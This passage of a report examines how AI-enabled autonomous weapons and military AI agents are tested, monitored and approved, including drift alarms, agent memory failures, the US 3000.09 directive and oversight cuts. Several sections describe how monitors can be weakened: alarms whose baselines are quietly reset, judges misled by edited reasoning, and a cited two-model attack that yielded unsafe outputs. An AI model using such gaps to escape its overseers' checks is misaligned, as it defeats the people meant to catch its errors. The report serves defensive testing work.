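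A predictable backup can also help the enemy. Auto GCAS on the F-16 always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, a manoeuvre that is easy to verify and familiar to pilots. If a combat drone always turned away from approaching objects, an enemy could make it break off its attack by sending a cheap drone at it.

The designers of Auto GCAS addressed such conflicts by ranking collision prevention third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It is meant to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots can also choose smaller safety margins for low flying.

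An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to make these choices, so its designers and commanders have to decide beforehand which limits it may break and in what circumstances. Testers then have to examine how the AI behaves without those limits, which is when a live test is most dangerous.

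## Behaviour that changes after approval

An official approves a weapon because one version of it passed tests in conditions that testers could arrange. Some months later the weapon may behave differently while the approval still stands, so the test results describe a system that is no longer in service. There are four main ways this can happen:

| Cause | Example | New version number? |
|---|---|---|
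| Software or model update | A new recogniser copes better with fog but mistakes ambulances for army trucks | Yes |
| Data drift | A drone moves from a dry front to a snowy one | No |
| Learning or memory | A ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid anything brown, including the track it needs | No |
| Other autonomous systems | A drone keeps 50 metres from other aircraft, and a new escort that follows at 40 metres pushes it out of its area | No |

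Data drift is distribution shift that builds up during service. The ground vehicle example is based on one in the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, which notes that learning in service is not yet widespread. Test results for a machine that learns in service describe it only as it was when tested. New learning can eventually replace nearly all of its original training, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

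A programme that retests a weapon only when there is a new version will miss three of the four causes. It may also miss a change in how people use the weapon. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit static targets such as buildings, but crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. The Department expects commanders to find new uses for autonomous weapons as well. These weapons will not always have an operator who can make a new use work, so testers will probably have to show that the weapon can perform it.

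### Testing after a weapon enters service

Because programmes can seldom test everything before deployment, the Department of Defense recommends post-acceptance testing, which continues after a weapon enters service.

Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, the data that fielded units send back. If 200 drones each fly five missions a week, they complete 3,000 missions in three weeks, far more than most test programmes could fly. But telemetry seldom shows whether a drone identified an object correctly, because nobody may ever check whether what it classified as a launcher was one. Jamming can also block the data, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not sent.

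A drift alarm has to work without knowing the correct answers, but it can count how often a recogniser gives a low-confidence answer. If 5 per cent of answers in testing were low-confidence, 1,000 images from service should produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 71. If snow raises the low-confidence rate to 9 per cent, there will be about 90 such answers, and the alarm will probably go off. In a batch of 100 images, the threshold is 12 and the same snow produces only about nine, so the alarm probably will not go off. Frames from a single flight are not independent, so a real alarm needs more images than these calculations suggest.

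An alarm that tracks how often the system is unsure misses errors the system makes confidently, as can happen when the enemy starts using captured tanks. Engineers can also weaken the alarm by resetting its normal level every month to match recent data. If it responds only to a rise of 4 percentage points above that level, the unsure rate could climb by 1 point a month from 5 to 25 per cent without setting it off.

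After each update, engineers rerun old tests to check that nothing has got worse. These regression tests are most useful when engineers compare the results image by image. Suppose an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 30 others, so the recogniser still gets 950 of 1,000 images right. If the new errors are all buses labelled as launchers, the weapon has become more dangerous to civilians.

Red teams can attack fielded weapons as well as new ones. A drone that has spent months at the front may have worn sensors, old maps and settings that its crew has changed, so it may have weaknesses that a new drone lacks. The main drawback is that troops cannot use a drone while the red team has it.

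If monitoring finds a serious problem, engineers may be able to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. DoD Manual 5000.101 directs test organisations to support this. Returning to an earlier version undoes a bad update, but it probably does little about drift, because the older model was usually trained on even less data from the new conditions. It can also bring back a flaw that the update fixed. If the system has a memory, engineers must also decide whether to restore the earlier memory, because nobody has tested the old software with the new memories.

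### When the rules call for a new test

In the manual, the Department of Defense requires each programme manager to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing, and must list the measures that testers will recheck as the system and the threat change. The manual gives new sensors, data and data feeds as examples of such changes. Test plans must specify when, how and how often the models are trained, and what regression testing follows.

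These rules cover updates and drift reasonably well on paper, but they set no thresholds for retesting. One manager might retest after any change to the model's parameters, whenever the model is unsure of more than 9 per cent of its answers in a week, and before the weapon moves to a new region. Another might retest only when the weapon gets a new sensor. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in June, would write into law a duty to monitor continuously for changes that call for more testing or legal review, but as introduced it sets no thresholds either.

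The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures mature, and this exclusion still seems to apply. In July 2026, the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name) still listed the original version of 9 December 2024, with no changes, in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The exclusion is a little awkward because testers are also meant to allow for hallucinations, which the manual defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. General rules on operational testing should still apply to a weapon that uses generative AI, but its testers cannot rely on the manual's AI procedures.

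### Weapons that change every week

Suppose a contractor updates a drone's software every week because the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. At 100 missions a day, testers need a month to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and by then the contractor has released four more versions.

After an update, testers can save time by reusing evidence about the parts that have not changed. This evidence is more convincing if the software runs in separate compartments, as on the Little Bird helicopter. Testers can also run a large set of simulated missions after each update, although the simulator will not include a new kind of jamming until somebody adds it.

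The army could then release the update in stages. Suppose it causes a dangerous error once in 50 missions on average. If ten drones get it first and fly three missions each, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. After 100 missions the chance is 87 per cent. The first drones could fly unarmed, which protects people on the ground but leaves the final decision to fire untested.

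The Department of Defense recognises that outdated or burdensome testing can delay a capability that troops need. A weekly cycle probably works for small changes to a well-understood drone. It is much less suitable for a new type of target or a new way of choosing targets, because testers can learn little about either from the old results.

### What AI agents do to test evidence

An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and work through a task in steps. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine whether existing tests suit agents that help commanders to direct forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from mainly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed a dozen experts. They then identified what each method takes for granted about the system under test.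 They arrived at eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It creates new sequences of actions, and two that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections are fixed | It can gain tools, databases and helper agents after approval |
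| Repeated trials come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small variations build up |
| Results stay valid until a declared change | Its memory alters its behaviour without a new version |
| Its objective is fixed | It changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send one another free text whose content nobody specified |
| A person can supervise it | It may do too much, too quickly, for a person to follow |

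The point about memory is the most convincing, because a memory is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The rest of the argument is plausible but untested. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. They did not run any agents and could not see classified practice. Armies have learned to work with human staff officers, who also choose their sources, remember things and change their priorities. Agents carry an added risk because a bad update can give every copy the same fault overnight, while officers differ from one another.

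They conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They identify ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting | Combat is hard to specify in advance |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Checks on every step, perhaps by an AI judge | Changing only the agent's written reasoning can mislead the judge |
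| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | Rules enforced whenever the agent uses a tool | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can distinguish a real change from normal variation | Many runs with the same starting memory | Averages can hide local instability |
| Testers can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Replays with parts of the memory altered | Few systems record where each memory came from |
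| Corrections reach everything that relied on the error in time | Links from each belief to its copies and consequences | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
| Confidence in single agents carries over to the team | Tests of the whole team in different arrangements | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Testers can observe and characterise messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | A well-formed message can still be false |
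| Testers can trace a failure and its spread | Known faults planted at handovers | The faults may not resemble real ones |
| Testers can detect emergent abilities or goals | Monitoring for changes in group behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Many of these methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The ten claims also do not cover human supervision, which Richard and colleagues left for later research.

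An agent keeps changing after approval, so one proposal is to set expiry conditions on the evidence for that approval and to make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, approval might lapse after 60 days, after a change of model, or when behaviour leaves the range measured in testing, whichever comes first. A fixed date is crude, but it works even if nobody notices that the agent has changed. Researchers don't yet know where to set these limits, so the first ones would be partly guesswork.

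### A guess that becomes a fact

In one of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It chooses which sensors to consult, and it passes its own inferences to the next watch without separating them from observations. This could go wrong as follows:

1. At 2 a.m. a radar detects a small boat. The agent guesses from its speed that it is hostile and stores that label.
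2. At 4 a.m. a new officer takes over and sees "hostile" on the screen, with nothing to show that it is a guess.
3. The agent treats the boat as identified and sends the patrol aircraft elsewhere, so no better evidence arrives.
4. At 6 a.m. the boat turns towards a warship, whose crew has a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

The agent's software has not changed since its approval, so nothing triggers a retest. Tests that began with an empty memory would not have revealed the problem. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would prevent it, but the new officer would then lose the information about the situation that the agent is meant to preserve.

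A better safeguard is to label each entry in the agent's memory as an observation or an inference. Engineers can also keep a copy of the agent exactly as approved and give it the same sensor data as the agent in service. Suppose the copy classifies the boat as hostile in 3 of 20 runs, while the agent in service does so in all 20. The difference probably comes from memory, and engineers can find the entry responsible by removing entries one at a time. They must then correct every plan that relied on that entry, including any that has already assigned a missile to the boat.

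This comparison can miss mistakes. The agent in service chose which sensors to use, so the recorded data contain no view from the patrol aircraft. Without that view, the copy may make the same mistake, and the comparison would then show no difference.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Agent Network builds on Palantir's work, which also underpins Maven, the system US forces used in the war on Iran. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight"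 throughout development and fielding. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reported that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents.

The announcement describes no tests, pass marks or retest criteria. Unpublished plans may include them, but outsiders cannot judge what "rigorous" means here. The Department says frontier AI companies are involved, so the agents probably use generative AI. If they do, DoD Manual 5000.101 does not cover them.

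The promise that commanders will make every decision depends on effective supervision. Supervision problems are the only group for which Richard and colleagues did not assess any remedies. They also argue that an agent takes on part of the decision when it chooses its sources. If it reads 500 reports and presents three options, the commander chooses among the three without seeing what the agent left out. Testers could plant a better option in the reports and record how often it reaches the commander. They could also record how often commanders reject the agents' options, and why, because an approval rate close to 100 per cent could mean that the options are excellent or that nobody is checking them.

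### Swarms and teams of agents

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of components or systems, and nobody programmed it into any of them. It can be useful, since a group may solve problems that a single machine cannot. It can also create a new hazard when an army simply buys more of the same drone.

Suppose each drone in a swarm mistakes a given bus for a launcher 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and accepts any label that two other drones have reported. In a swarm of 20, at least two drones make the mistake 6 per cent of the time, and all 20 then treat the bus as a target. In a swarm of 50, this happens 26 per cent of the time, although each drone would still pass its own test. Requiring a majority to agree would almost eliminate the problem if the errors were independent, but drones with identical recognisers may all misidentify the same bus.

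An engineer can calculate this risk because the sharing rule is simple. Agents that exchange free text are harder to analyse, so testers have to measure the team's behaviour. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker combined two AI models to get unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. Attacks on the individual models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that tests of separate models can badly underestimate the risk from using them together. It is not evidence that a team will become dangerous by itself, because the attacker deliberately created the combination.

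Such effects are hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, who found that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers need many runs to distinguish an effect from that variation. Suppose an extra agent raises a team's failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 430 runs with the extra agent and 430 without it.

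The number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of agent types. Ten types can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, even with no more than one agent of each type. Richard and colleagues discuss a rule that any change in a team's membership or structure should reopen its approval. This is sensible for a small, stable team, but a swarm that loses a drone every hour would also lose its approval every hour. Testers could instead approve a range, such as 10 to 25 drones of one type, and test most heavily at its ends.

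### Whether to freeze the model

Armies could forbid any change to a model after approval. This would keep every unit identical and make accidents easier to investigate. It would also prevent unsafe updates and learning, but the weather, the enemy and other machines could still change.

A frozen model can become less safe over time as enemies find its weaknesses. If an enemy finds a pattern of shadows that causes a drone to attack buses, the drone needs an update or new limits on its use. The Department of Defense also notes that trustworthy learning systems could have significant advantages over static ones, whose responses an enemy can predict.

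Whether it is safer to freeze a drone's software after approval or keep updating it depends on how quickly the enemy adapts and how many faulty updates the tests catch. Suppose a drone with frozen software starts with one wrong attack per 1,000 missions, and enemy decoys double that rate every two months. It averages about 3.4 per 1,000 over the first six months. Monthly updates keep the rate at one per 1,000, except that one update in 20 has an undetected fault that raises the rate to 20 per 1,000 for a month. The updated drone averages about 2 per 1,000, so it is safer. If the decoys took two years to double the rate, the frozen drone would be safer, averaging about 1.1 per 1,000 over the same six months.

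Engineers could freeze a weapon's interlock, area limits and the code that checks permission to fire, while still updating the recogniser after regression tests and a staged release. Richard and colleagues discuss freezing the parts of an agent that carry out actions while letting other parts adapt. They also point to US medical device rules, which let a manufacturer get a limited range of later changes approved in advance. A weapons programme might get advance approval to add pictures of known vehicle types in snow, but need a full retest before adding a new class of target.

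Learning during combat is harder to justify when it affects the choice of target, because nobody can check the new behaviour before the weapon uses it. Even a careful division between frozen and changing parts can fail if a frozen part relies on a changing one. For example, a frozen rule that holds fire whenever the recogniser's confidence score is low gives less protection after an update that raises the scores without improving accuracy.

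## The decision to field a weapon and the state of independent testing

When an official decides whether to field a weapon, its programme may have thousands of simulated missions, a red-team report, a proof about the interlock and a log of every time a monitor took over. The official probably ran none of the tests but must judge whether this evidence is enough. Even good results can leave a gap that nobody has noticed. An assurance case, which is a structured argument linking a claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it, helps to expose such gaps.

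### An assurance case for one claim

Take the claim that a drone will not attack outside its assigned area. No single test covers it, so engineers break it into narrower claims that evidence can support:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses to fire at a point outside the area | Formal proof, failure-path tests | The proof concerns the calculated position, not the true one |
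| The calculated position is right to within 20 metres | Flights compared with range radar, red-team attempts to fake satellite signals | The enemy may have a better method than the red team |
| A missile aimed inside the area lands inside it | Live firings, a safety margin along the boundary | Live firings are few |
| The loaded area is the one the commander chose | Operator trials with seeded errors | Crews in trials may be unusually alert |
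| The drone in service matches the one tested | A software check before each flight | The check does not detect worn sensors |

The chance that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the five narrower claims fails on at most 1 mission in 1,000, the drone attacks outside its area on at most 5 missions in 1,000.

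If the navigation evidence consists of 300 flights without a serious error, the 3/n rule supports an upper limit of only 1 serious error in 100 flights, and the total rises to 14 in 1,000. Another proof about the software would hardly change this, but 2,700 more clean flights would bring the total back to 5 in 1,000. Navigation would probably still be the weakest part of the case, because even those flights would provide little evidence about a new kind of jamming.

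The total is also less certain than the individual limits. If the five limits came from separate tests, each at 95 per cent confidence, an official could be only about 77 per cent confident (0.95⁵) that all five were right.

An assurance case can mislead if its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. A contractor paid to argue that a drone is safe could easily make the same assumption because of a good average test score. One precaution is to have an independent team write its own list of ways each claim could be false.

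### What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules for deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive sets conditions for developing and fielding autonomous weapons but does not ban any type of them.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must have its hardware and software verified and undergo realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or request operator input. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour and check that safety features still work after later changes.

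The directive sets no pass marks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because an error rate that is tolerable for a weapon that attacks ships in the open ocean would be too high for one used in a town. But it means that the officials who approve a weapon must largely decide for themselves what is acceptable.

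An autonomous weapon also needs a senior review, unless an exemption applies. Three officials must approve it before formal development and three again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review, and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that:

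- trained operators can understand the weapon, switch its functions on and off and exercise appropriate judgment
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended
- somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use
- lawyers have completed a legal review

A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially".

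Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at materiel, meaning equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
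- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

A drone that hunts for vehicles on its own therefore needs six signatures, while a gun that uses the same recogniser to defend a base from drones, with an operator watching, may need none. The difference is reasonable if the operator can stop a mistake and the targets are uncrewed. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption because it defends fixed sites and an operator can stop it from firing, yet it shot down crewed aircraft in 2003.

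In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still formally apply, but the officials who would have asked to see the test results no longer review the weapon.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had needed a review, or any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision the Pentagon declined to comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Both requests seem modest, because the Pentagon could publish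 the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without naming a weapon.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum gives little detail on what should change. The update must account for the rapid progress of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up adoption and removing "unnecessary barriers".

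The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is a very demanding standard, and Shaya's radar recogniser, which lost most of its accuracy in new settings, would fall far short of it. The memorandum also sets a 120-day deadline for standardised methods of testing national security AI and orders a plan for an AI test range.

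The updated directive was due by 3 September. It was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 directive is the latest version that outsiders can read, so they can't yet tell what the update changes.

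The Pentagon is moving faster on other plans. According to a memo of 30 November, it aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline in June. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident on purpose. Gallego (2026) asked whether the department had assessed this threat. Red teams could usefully ask the same question, since their threat models more often assume that the enemy is trying to save its own vehicles.

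Others want the directive to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues that an autonomous weapon system should include the software that picks targets and directs drones, as well as the drones. The change would close a gap, since most of the decision may be made in that software. It might not cover Agent Network, which the Pentagon says does not select or strike targets autonomously.

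### British rules and Article 36

The British Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), apply to all military AI, from logistics to weapons, throughout its life. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Since 2022, British policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

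The two countries differ more clearly in how they present the evidence. British military safety rules call for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The American directive gives senior officials a list of points to verify. The list makes it harder to forget a topic, but with a safety case the programme has to explain why its evidence is enough. A programme could combine them by writing a short assurance case for each point on the list.

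Lawyers also have to approve a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts legal reviews under its own rules. No international body checks the reviews, and states rarely publish them.

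A legal review of a weapon that uses machine learning can be only as reliable as the tests it draws on. The law forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and lawyers could once judge this largely from how a weapon worked. For a drone trained to recognise targets, they need to know how often it mistakes buses for launchers in the places where commanders will use it. If they see only an average score from tests on two kinds of bare ground, they may approve the drone for use in a city. The law also sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful.

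Updates also complicate legal review. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not specify whether an old weapon with a retrained recogniser counts as new. The American directive is more explicit and requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous weapon as well as when it buys one. If an army updates its drones every week, its lawyers will have to decide which updates need a review, probably using thresholds that testers have yet to agree on.

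### Cuts at the operational test office

These rules depend on people who can examine the evidence and are free to reject it. In the United States, the most important of them work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The armed services run most operational tests, but DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results, which provides a check on testers who may want their own service's weapon to pass.

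In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and wrote that these functions did not help get the best weapons to troops quickly. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The budget cut was almost 80 per cent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

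The office also has fewer programmes to oversee. In August 2025 it removed 94 of the 251 on its list, leaving 157, according to a letter of complaint that October from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. If all 30 remaining posts are filled, each civilian now covers about five programmes, up from between two and three. These averages ignore military staff and treat all programmes as equal work, but they suggest that the remaining programmes get less oversight too. The letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for putting Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, on the list.

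*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the changes. Warren's letter quotes its finding that they "reduced DOT&E's ability to oversee operational and live fire testing". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds GAO's warning that new weapons may reach troops before DOT&E can catch their problems. GAO (2026) reported that DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload in June 2026, more than a year after the cuts, although this analysis would have been more useful before them.

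A rule that limits DOT&E to its statutory functions may harm the testing of autonomous weapons more than most other testing. Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than statute, assigns DOT&E to develop realistic test standards for these weapons, including standards for data collection after fielding. The rule puts that work at risk, although the Pentagon has not published a list of what the office stopped doing, and the work may well continue.

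None of this shows that a particular weapon went untested, and the Pentagon may be right that some of the office's work duplicated work the services were doing. The best argument for duplicate testing is Patriot, which the Army sent to war with classification errors that its own tests had already found.

### The missing test reports

In August 2026 DOT&E removed its public reports from its website, and members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that openness about whether major weapons are safe and effective is one of the office's most important functions.

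The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The concern is legitimate because a report that a drone's recogniser fails in snow would help an enemy. But the Pentagon had removed only the links, and on 17 August the annual reports were still on the same website. POGO then republished them. Removing the links can't have done much to protect reports that anyone could already have copied. The removal may matter more as a sign of what the Pentagon intends for future reports.

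POGO argues for publication by citing the history of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Defense News reports that lawmakers put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after allegations that Army officials had misled them about how well the vehicle performed. Congress can still receive a classified report, so secrecy alone would not recreate that situation, but it would keep the results from independent engineers, journalists and possibly other programmes that use the same component.

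### Three of ten posts

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division promotes safe and lawful use of AI across the Pentagon, partly through testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

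Both figures come from GAO's 14 October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, which also records 378 uses of AI across the department in February. The armed services and agencies do most of the work of carrying out the plan. The people in the three filled posts are supposed to give them tools and advice rather than inspect every system themselves.

The council through which these organisations coordinate did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO recommended a clear division of roles, a meeting schedule and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed.

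GAO also surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some may pose little danger. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a bad sign, because a system's performance can change even when no new version has been released.

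Before approving an AI-enabled autonomous weapon, the senior reviewers must verify that it is consistent with the 2022 plan. If nearly half the plan's tasks are unfinished, the reviewers may lack some of the tools they need for that check.

### The dispute over speed

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense raises the case of a partly tested system that might save lives if commanders deployed it now. The case for doing so has four premises:

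1. People are dying whom the weapon could save.
2. On the evidence so far, it will probably prevent more harm than it causes.
3. Further testing would cost more lives through delay than it would save by finding faults.
4. If a fault appears in service, the army will notice and can withdraw the weapon.

Premise 1 is clearly true in some wars. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that most become useless once jamming cuts their link to the operator. An army that waits two years for a drone that can finish its mission without that link will lose soldiers in the meantime.

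In peacetime, the argument for fielding a weapon quickly has to assume a future war, and it becomes an argument about learning. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* is similarly urgent, calling drones and autonomous systems the most important battlefield innovation of this generation. But CSIS is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. It writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, and also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. It also recommends gaining experience in American training and exercises, with systematic evaluation. This supports testing sooner and more often, but gives little support to fielding a weapon without tests.

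Premise 2 depends on what the weapon replaces. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle once in 200 attacks may be an improvement on unguided artillery. Testers can check this by running both weapons through the same scenarios, but early evidence tends to come from easy conditions, which make the new weapon look better than it is. The people who benefit from the weapon also may not be the people it puts at risk. A commander can accept a risk on behalf of soldiers who will benefit from the drone, but nobody has asked the passengers of a bus it might hit by mistake whether they accept that risk.

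In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that February that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that these weapons might one day be important for national defence. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive action against the company.

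Amodei's statement deserves weight because a company seldom calls its own product unreliable when a contract is at stake. But it is limited evidence because it was about general-purpose models as of February 2026, which have improved quickly since, and a small recogniser trained only on vehicles may be more or less reliable than they are. Human Rights Watch goes a little too far in concluding from the dispute that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The objection in the June memorandum is to any company being able to block the military's use of an AI system, and a government can refuse to give a supplier that power and still test the weapon properly itself.

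An example with invented numbers shows that premises 3 and 4 are connected. Suppose a drone will save four lives a month if it works properly, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault and will cause 30 deaths a month. Three more months of testing would certainly reveal the fault.

- Expected cost of waiting: 0.9 × 4 × 3 = 10.8 lives
- Expected cost of fielding now: 0.1 × 30 = 3 lives for each month the fault goes unnoticed

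Testing first is better than fielding now if the army would otherwise take more than 3.6 months to notice the fault. If the tests would catch the fault only half the time, that threshold doubles to 7.2 months. This supports critics of slow testing, since a poor test may not be worth waiting for, but it also supports making the tests better.

How soon an army would notice a fault depends on the type of fault. It will notice on the first day if a drone crashes on take-off. If a drone mistakes buses for launchers, the army may not find out for months, because its operators may record each strike as a success. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for the errors that matter most to civilians.

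An army may also notice a fault without acting on it, as happened with the false tracks seen in Jordan. Once an army relies on a weapon, withdrawing it has its own disadvantages. Fielding a weapon in a hurry can lead to the army losing the capability it wanted, much as the restrictions after the second shootdown sidelined Patriot.

The case for delay is weaker when the delay has no end date. No amount of testing can rule out a hidden fault, so anyone who asks for more tests should be able to name the result that would change the decision. A general feeling that AI is not ready is a poor reason to wait if soldiers are dying, but it is reasonable to wait for a specific test, such as three thousand flights against satellite jamming.

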